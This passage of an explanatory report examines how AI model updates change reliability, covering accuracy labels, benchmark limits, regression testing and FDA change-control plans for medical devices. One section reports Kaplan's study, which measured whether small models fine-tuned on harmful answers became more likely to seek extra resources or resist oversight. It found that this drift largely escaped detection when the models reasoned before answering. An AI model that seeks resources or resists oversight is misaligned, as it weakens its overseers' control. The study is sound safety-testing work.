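Updates add another kind of disagreement. In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different diagnosis. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses from the same details at the same time if they update their copies of a system separately.

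Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity." It occurs when even experts who inspect a system can't explain why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one. He distinguishes it from ordinary opacity, which is the inability to explain why a single version gives the answer it does. Update opacity matters most to people who already know a system well, because they have formed expectations that the new version may not meet.

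Published figures for both versions help only partly. In an earlier example, Ruth's assistant went from 950 right answers in 1,000 to 980, and the old version had been right on all 20 questions the new one got wrong. Exactly one version is right on 70 questions, and the new one is right on 50 of those. If Ruth always preferred the new answer on those 70 questions, she would be right 71% of the time. That is better than always preferring the old answer, but to do better still she would need to know why the answer had changed.

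Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard. Human experts also change their minds, often without telling colleagues why, and doctors follow clinical guidelines whose revisions they may not understand. He accepts that update opacity is a problem with people too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent and poorly explained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks AI is the greater concern. An expert can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and small changes in what she knows rarely transform her judgement, whereas a minor update can affect a model dramatically. A single system may also influence millions of decisions.

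The argument about questions is less convincing for chatbots than for the diagnostic systems Hatherley has in mind, because Ruth can ask her assistant why it now gives a different threshold. Its reply may include a source she can check, which would settle the matter. If it only describes how its reasoning has changed, she has little reason to rely on that description, because the new version normally has no record of how the old one reached its answer. People also invent reasons after the fact, so chatbots differ from them in degree. The argument about scale still holds for chatbots.

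He then considers several remedies. Standard explanation tools describe only the current version, and model cards, the short documents in which developers report a model's test results, often go out of date. He thinks testing each new version is essential, but the important measure is how well the person and the system perform together, and a better system can still disrupt that. The table shows the remedies aimed more directly at updates.

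| Remedy | What users would get | Limits, according to Hatherley |
|---|---|---|
| "Bi-factual" explanations | An account of why the old and new versions answered differently | It would only approximate the real reasons and might make people overconfident |
| Update cards | Accuracy, error boundaries and biases after each update | They are impractical if updates come every other day, and too general to explain a particular answer |
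| Higher compatibility scores | Fewer new errors where the old version was right | Accuracy may improve less, and some fields, such as sepsis diagnosis, have no agreed right answers |
| Interpretable models | Reasoning that people can follow in every version | They may be less accurate, though he notes that researchers dispute how often |

Hatherley thinks that, until better remedies exist, interpretable models may often be the best choice when the stakes are high. This is practical advice for a hospital choosing a system to predict one disease, but it doesn't help Ruth, because no model simple enough for her to follow can answer open-ended questions about tax.

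### Reading about errors and meeting them

Whether published figures would improve people's trust also depends on how people use them. Psychologists have found that people treat the same odds differently depending on whether they read them or learn them from experience. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues offered people choices such as a certain gain of 3 or an 80% chance of gaining 4. Some read the odds. Others pressed buttons to sample each option as often as they liked before choosing. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The samplers behaved as if the chance of getting nothing were lower than 20%.

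Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. One cause is that small samples often miss rare events. The typical participant drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times from each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble that fails 20% of the time has a 21% chance of seeing no failures. The problem can be worse with AI tools, because the errors that matter most may be much rarer. If an assistant gives a payroll figure in the wrong currency once in 100 answers, 37% of people who check 100 answers will miss the error.

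People who do see an error may react too strongly, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) summarises the 2015 finding that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans did. This reaction isn't universal, and the paper also cites research by Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people trusted a prediction more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

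These two tendencies could divide the users of a single tool. If the tool is right 98% of the time and each user checks 20 answers, about two-thirds of them will see no errors and may conclude that it is almost perfect. The other third will see at least one error, and some of them may give up on the tool. One of the better arguments for publishing a reliability figure is that it would give both groups the same starting point.

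### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested what happens when people have both a published figure and some experience. In their first experiment, 1,994 people used a model's predictions to help them with the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later reused. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, they all learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%.

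Before seeing the scores, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After they saw the scores, it explained only 1.4%, although the effect was still clear.

An ideal learner who fully trusted the stated figures would have changed their estimates much less than participants did. The figures came from 500 speed daters, so 20 more cases should lower an estimate of 95% only to 94% and raise one of 60% only to 61%. But participants had good reason to doubt that a figure from other cases applied to the ones they saw. It made sense for them to give weight to their own results, though 20 cases were too few to justify much confidence.

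In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's observed accuracy was either 100% or 55%. Among people who saw it get everything right, those told its accuracy was 90% followed it more than those told 60%. Among people who saw it get 55% right, the stated figure made no clear difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), both stated and observed accuracy mattered.

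In the first experiment, people followed the model more after seeing the scores, even when they had been told it was 95% accurate and it scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues think that people compared the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had done as well. A published figure may therefore mean more to someone who knows her own error rate. Ruth can't tell whether to defer to a tool that is 90% accurate until she knows how often she is right without it.

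The experiments used simple models from before the chatbot era. Participants received their "experience" as a percentage on a screen and never learned which predictions had been wrong. The experiments therefore compare one summary with another and don't show how people weigh a published figure against a vivid mistake.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a later study of similar tools, found that stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's trust in a model and their willingness to follow its predictions more than the confidence it reported. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the same information as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and describing the risk of error had more effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) made stated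 accuracy easier to understand by comparing it with familiar things, but this did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

### Accuracy labels when the AI keeps changing

Published figures did better in a more recent experiment. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions about loans, hotel reviews and possible skin cancers. For each one, people could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. They then learned whether the answer was right. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A new set of ten replaced the old one after every decision, so nothing people learned about a particular AI applied to the next. Ruth would be in a similar position if her assistant changed every time she used it.

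From experience, participants could learn only how many of the AIs were bad, and their estimates did not clearly improve over the 30 rounds. Some participants also saw an accuracy label on each AI. The label was high for every good AI, but also for a third of the bad ones, which represented systems that do well in tests and badly in use.

| Bad AIs among the ten | AIs with a high label | Good AIs among those | Average chance that a high-label AI is right | Extra coins earned per ten decisions with labels |
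|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% | 8 (could be chance) |

A right answer earned 30 coins, so the gain from labels was equal to about one extra right answer in ten when most AIs were good. People handed over about as many decisions as before but chose better AIs. The labels helped much less when most AIs were bad, because three of every four high labels were then misleading. A published figure is therefore useful only to the extent that an AI's performance in tests predicts its performance in use.

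Another 30 people saw everything about each AI and could always identify the good one. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, and lost an average of 147 coins as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. These people already had the right figure, so better information alone would not have helped them much.

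Telling people about an AI's weaknesses has had modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction. They rated individual predictions differently from people who had received the least information, but their overall trust in the system did not clearly differ after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases in any group.

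The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's ratings were, and the introduction explained about 3%. However, the AI's accuracy differed between the sets of cases, so two people with identical trust would get different calibration scores if they saw different sets. The shares were much closer for the ratings themselves, at 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

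A warning may also put people off good advice. In the master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) reports that a cue about the AI's limits made people agree less with wrong advice, but perhaps also with right advice, though the evidence for both effects was limited.

### What a single figure leaves out

A published figure could mislead even someone who used it perfectly if her questions differed from the tester's. Suppose a model gets 98% of easy questions right and 58% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy questions, it scores 90%. If only 30% of a user's questions are easy, it gets 70% of that user's questions right.

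An update can even move the two numbers in opposite directions.

| Version | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Published score (80% easy) | Reliability for Ruth (30% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 98% | 58% | 90% | 70% |
| New | 100% | 52% | 90.4% | 66.4% |

The provider could truthfully announce an improvement, and Ruth would make more mistakes. Real scores vary at least as much between tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models perceive images, found such variation within that single ability. Accuracy at counting objects ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, while the best scores for visual reasoning and for recognising text were 50.0% and 45.3%. GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour.

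Readers can also misunderstand what a figure measures. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% on its test of factual knowledge. This means that, among the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

A model can therefore have a higher hallucination rate and make fewer errors. Suppose an old version answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%. A new version answers 70 correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its rate is 60%, even though it gives fewer wrong answers. Someone who checks everything may not mind a model that guesses. A user like Owen, who accepts every answer, needs to know how many are wrong.

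An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into closely related sets of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, their average score fell to 85.8%.

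Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right, independently, will get all four right 89% of the time. The result is still useful to someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised on a task with many steps. These errors are also hard to learn from, because the top models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so their failures did not show users whole tasks to avoid.

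The 86% figure isn't an estimate of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Ruth would probably get better results on written questions, since 73% of the errors involved visual perception. But smaller models were far less consistent, and one scored only 18.6% under the stricter rule. So a figure for a company's best model may be a poor guide to the one on its free plan. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of stability: whether a model behaves the same way when given an identical prompt again, and whether it does so when irrelevant details change. Ruth needs both, because she never words a question exactly as a tester did.

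The tests change as well. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index on 27 October, it removed knowledge-test questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the revised index in the announcement and 59 in the firm's comparison three weeks later. The one-point difference could come from the model, the test or chance, so Ruth shouldn't read it as an improvement.

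One good reason to change a test is that developers can train models on public questions, which raises the models' scores without making them more useful. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to questions it keeps private, "to prevent gaming", and by October 60% of the index used private questions or answers. But users can't check whether private questions resemble their own.

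### How much weight to give a published figure

Ruth can combine the published figure with her own checks by using it as her starting estimate in the Beta-Bernoulli formula from earlier. Suppose the published figure is 95%, and she checks 20 randomly chosen answers and finds 16 right, or 80%. Her new estimate depends on how many checked answers she thinks the published figure is worth.

| Weight of the published 95% | Typical difference she expects between it and her own reliability figure | Estimate after 16 right out of 20 |
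|---|---|---|
| 5 answers | 9 points | 83% |
| 20 answers | 5 points | 87.5% |
| 200 answers | 1.5 points | 94% |

The middle column, which is the standard deviation of her starting belief, offers a way to choose the weight. For a published figure p and a typical difference d, both written as decimals, the weight is:

S = p(1 − p) / d² − 1

The weight Ruth gives the published figure should depend mainly on how well it carries over to her own questions, not on the number of questions in the test. A test of 10,000 questions measures reliability on those questions almost perfectly, but the tool's reliability on hers may differ. If she thinks the difference could easily be 5 points, the figure should count for about as much as 20 of her own checks.

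The similarity of the tasks should count most. A figure for payroll questions under her country's rules might deserve a weight of 200, and one for general knowledge perhaps 5. If a tester publishes separate scores for different kinds of task, she can roughly estimate d from their spread. The average will probably carry over fairly well if the scores are all within 2 or 3 points of each other, but may not carry over at all if they differ by 40.

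The figure should also come from the version she is using. Outsiders can't currently confirm that an answer came from the version a company tested, so some doubt remains even when the names match exactly. The settings matter too, because Artificial Analysis compares leading models at their highest effort settings, and Ruth's app may use much less computing on each question.

Finally, she should give more weight to figures from a tester with no stake in the result. Erlei and colleagues point out that providers have an incentive to publish favourable results and leave out unfavourable ones. If a company runs ten tests and reports only the best three, each figure may be accurate, but together they may make the tool look better than it is. An outside tester avoids that problem, but its test questions may still be nothing like the ones she asks.

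Her own results can also show that she chose the wrong weight. A tool that was right 95% of the time on her questions would make four or more errors in 20 answers only 1.6% of the time. If she had given the published figure a weight of 200, that many errors should make her doubt that the figure applies to her work, not just lower her estimate by a point. This holds only if she chose the 20 answers at random rather than because they looked doubtful.

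Her starting weight would matter less as she made more checks. If she checked 200 answers and found 80% right, a starting weight of 5 would give an estimate of 80%, and a weight of 20 would give 81%. But 200 checks would take her 100 days, and her assistant may well change before then. The published figure will therefore affect her estimate for much of the time she uses any one version. It will have the most effect on the first day, when she has no checks of her own.

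## What users' own tests and notices of change can add

If Ruth keeps a fixed set of questions whose answers she knows, she can put them all to a new version on its first day and compare the results with the old version's. If she relied instead on two checks a day, she would need 50 days to collect 100 results. Her questions also come from her own work, unlike those in a published test.

### Building the set

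Software developers call this regression testing, because it checks for things that used to work and no longer do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen test set that covers core tasks and past failures. Developers would rerun it whenever the model version, the prompts or the documents behind the tool change.

Ruth could draw her questions from eight months of real work, using past failures to see what an update has fixed and past successes to see what it has broken. She should include successes that looked easy, because it is hard to predict which ones an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. Updates did not simply break the answers the old version had been least sure of. On one set of short programming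 tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

However, many questions won't show whether a model has changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to pairs of small models, ten times each. With Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3, about two-thirds of the questions were useless for this because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Ruth therefore needs plenty of questions that the old version sometimes gets wrong.

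A set chosen this way is good for detecting change but poor for estimating reliability. If a third of the questions are past failures, the score will probably be well below the assistant's reliability on ordinary work. To estimate that reliability, she also needs questions picked at random, and she should score the two groups separately.

She should record every answer and keep the wording and settings the same. She should also ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, so that her earlier corrections can't influence the answers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, treats changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest case. If results differ afterwards, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

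### Comparing two versions question by question

Suppose Ruth puts 100 questions to both versions and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The score has fallen from 90 to 82. If she treats the two scores as separate samples, the p value is about 0.10, which means that two equally reliable versions would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

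But both versions answered the same questions. On 88 of them they did equally well or equally badly, so those questions don't show which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the other 12. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is:

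2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.039

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of the 12 questions could favour a particular version, and 4,096 is the number of possible outcomes. The p value is therefore about 0.04.

Putting the same questions to both versions can reduce the number needed, because separate samples may differ in difficulty by chance. With separate samples, Ruth needed about 430 answers per version to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. If 6% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 220 questions put to both versions would be enough.

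The list of lost questions may be more useful to her than the p value. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are about dates, but seven of the ten lost questions are. If the losses were random, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. She would then know that the new version is worse and that she should check its answers about dates more often.

### Allowing for ordinary variation

The 12 changed results overstate the effect of the update, because even an unchanged model's answers vary from one run to the next. Ruth can measure this variation by running the question set twice on the old version. If those two runs differ on six questions, three in each direction, then about six of the 12 changes would probably have happened without an update. She should subtract those six before judging how much the update changed.

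Random changes in both directions tend to cancel out, and McNemar's test allows for them, so the overall fall of eight is still evidence of a decline. But perhaps three of the ten losses are due to chance. She can find the real losses by asking those ten questions several more times.

The second run also keeps her from blaming an update for errors the old version might have made too. The old version may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. If she reruns only the questions it got right, the score can only stay the same or fall, so she could see a decline even without an update. She should compare the new version with a fresh run of the old one, not with the answers that led her to choose the questions.

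Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using ten runs per question and found 425 questions on which accuracy had reliably changed. Comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of these, and a quarter of the 329 questions it flagged as changed had not reliably changed. The single runs were done without randomness and the repeated runs with it, which may explain some of the disagreement. Three runs per question would have given most of the precision of ten.

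Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. A lawyer who read only the overall score would have expected an improvement, but in law the losses outnumbered the gains.

### How to find the limits of a test

Kaplan shows how to do such a comparison carefully. The study measured whether two small open models had become more likely to seek extra resources, resist oversight or comply with harmful requests. The same method would work for checking whether their answers were correct, which the study did not measure.

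First, Kaplan compared each version with itself. Every version answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about seeking resources, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. Two of 40 comparisons wrongly indicated a real change, as expected with a 5% error rate.

Kaplan then trained the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create changes of known strength. The table shows how much less often Qwen3.5-9B declined extra resources after this training than a copy trained only on correct advice did.

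| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning off | Fall with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

The test detected large changes, but when the model could reason before answering, the test missed most of them until the harmful share was very high. Kaplan did not test whether the same holds for accuracy. If it does, Ruth could miss a decline by testing the assistant at a slower, more careful setting than the one she uses for work.

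Kaplan calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, it was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer and 6.5 to 11 points for more variable models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Six wordings of one question added less information than six separate questions would have, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

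In Ruth's example, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so her limit is between 9 and 10. She was somewhat lucky to detect a fall of 8. If she finds no clear difference after the next update, she should conclude only that a large change is unlikely.

Kaplan also found that an unchanged model's results differed by up to 3 points between servers, so Ruth should do her two baseline runs on different days. The study did not test any provider's updates, and it is still unclear how well the method would detect them.

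### Testing an update before adopting it

A company that builds software on a language model could test a new version of the model before its customers use it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that the company write down what the model must do, group its tests by risk and hold back any version that fails a group. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, get the output format right every time and commit no security violations.

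The proposal has not been properly evaluated. In its trial, 25 prompts were run by hand three to five times each on seven Claude models, through the web interface. Results on tasks with a strict output format changed more between models than results on database and login code did. But no company used the procedure to accept or reject updates, so the trial can't show whether the procedure prevents harm or how many good updates it would block.

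One of their examples shows why the baseline matters. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But they also saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation could explain the failure. They admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. If an acceptable version is right 95% of the time, a rule that requires at least 19 right answers out of 20 will still reject it in 26% of tests.

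To refuse an update, a developer has to pin a snapshot, which means that her software keeps asking for it by name. What she has learned about the model then stays relevant for longer, and she can run both versions side by side before switching. Pinning has several costs:

- She misses improvements. If the newer version is right 95% of the time and hers 90%, she gets five more wrong answers in every 100.
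- When the provider withdraws the snapshot, she may have to move several versions ahead at once.
- Filters and routing can still change around the fixed weights.

Sheng and Lu tried a compromise in which the new version answers most questions and the old one takes over where the new one seems likely to fail. The method is only a proof of concept, and it relies on internal measurements that closed models don't provide.

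Ruth can't pin the model in her chatbot app, so she can use her tests only to learn how to adjust after an update. If she were notified of updates, she would know when to run the tests, and if the notice also listed which tasks had changed, she could test those first. For silent updates, *AI Assurance* recommends continuous testing. In its example, a travel assistant sometimes fails to list non-stop flights first after a silent update. No error message appears, and the change goes unnoticed for weeks. If Ruth ran her tests once a month, a silent update would go untested for about two weeks on average.

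### Planned updates to medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have turned testing and notices into a formal procedure. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. If the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its 2025 version recommend that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

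The manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria in advance, so it can't choose a standard that the new version happens to meet. The FDA also recommends stating in the labelling that updates may change the device's performance. After an update, the labelling should describe the change and the device's current performance, which is much more than chatbot users usually learn.

Fibresolve, a program that looks for signs of a lung-scarring disease in chest scans, has been through such an update. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, including staff of the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, up from 86.6%. The plan required evidence that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage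 points or more, and the new version met that requirement.

The versions disagreed about ten patients. The team reports a p value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, but the test seems to compare how often each version diagnosed the disease, and both did so 63 times. The published rates imply that the new version was correct for eight of the ten patients and the old version for two, which gives a p value of about 0.11. The new version may well be better, but ten disagreements are too few to be sure. A paired test of reliability has to compare right and wrong answers, because two versions can give the same number of positive diagnoses and still differ in accuracy.

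These plans are not yet common. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024. They also cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies as a problem for more innovative AI devices. A general-purpose chatbot would be especially hard to cover this way. On 18 August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

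### Would ordinary users do this?

Enthusiasts often try models on their own tasks. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics* and found that 82% had done so. But they recruited the volunteers through social media, and nearly all had a technical background. Informal trials also rarely have an answer key or a fixed set of questions.

At a minute per question, 100 questions would take Ruth an hour and forty minutes. With a new model every 77 days, that comes to about eight hours a year, plus the repeat runs, and most people probably wouldn't spend that long. A set of 30 questions about dates would take half an hour and have a fair chance of revealing a large decline. Bookkeepers could also share a set and divide the work, or a trade body could run it for them. The result would be a published figure, but one based on questions like theirs.

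Even a diligent user who tests a tool with 100 questions has an 82% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 500 answers. She can add questions for faults she knows about, but not for ones that nobody has seen.

The answers also go out of date. When the government changes a payroll threshold, Ruth has to correct her answer key, or she will mark a better version wrong for giving the new, correct figure. Her work changes too, so she should replace some questions from time to time and keep enough of the old ones to compare versions fairly.

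Open-ended work has no answer key, so for a letter to a supplier she could list requirements, such as the right amount and deadline and no promise that the firm can't keep. To compare the quality of the writing, she could ask Owen to hide which version wrote each letter, since people tend to expect a new version to be better.

Another AI model could do the grading. Kaplan argues that a grader's constant errors cancel out when it judges both versions, unless the change is one it can't detect. But the result can depend heavily on the choice of questions. When Itzhak and colleagues had AI judges take the view of a beginner programmer, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on standard prompts and 77% on prompts rewritten for a beginner. The judges were not real beginners, so the result shows how much the prompts can affect such a test, but not which model beginners would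 prefer.

### Checking every important answer instead

Ruth could instead stop estimating reliability and check every answer that matters. This works from the first day of a new version, even an unannounced one. If she checks every filing date, a version that gets more of them wrong will do her little harm. She also gets an unbiased record of the assistant's reliability on dates, because she isn't checking only the ones that look suspicious.

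But she still needs some idea of the error rate to decide which answers are worth checking. Checking saves her time or money on average when:

error rate × share of errors a check finds × cost of a mistake > cost of a check

| Error rate | Share of errors a check finds | A mistake must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 14 checks |
| 5% | 70% | 29 checks |
| 1% | 70% | 143 checks |

As a tool improves, fewer answers are worth checking. An update can make the remaining errors harder to spot, so the middle column may change too.

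Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a similar calculation for companies, which adds up the costs of running the model, retrying, human review and expected failures. For severe harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a serious clinical error, they set limits that a company must not exceed, however much time or money it would save. An individual could follow the same principle and always check a medicine dose, even if the assistant has never got one wrong.

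Checking an AI tool's answer isn't worth the time when it takes almost as long as doing the work. If a user can answer a question herself in ten minutes, and the tool takes one minute and the check nine, she saves nothing. A lawyer who wants to know whether an AI tool missed a relevant case may have to repeat the whole search. She could repeat a random sample of searches instead, but the result would be imprecise. If she repeated 20 searches and found nothing missing, the tool could still be missing cases in up to about 14% of searches.
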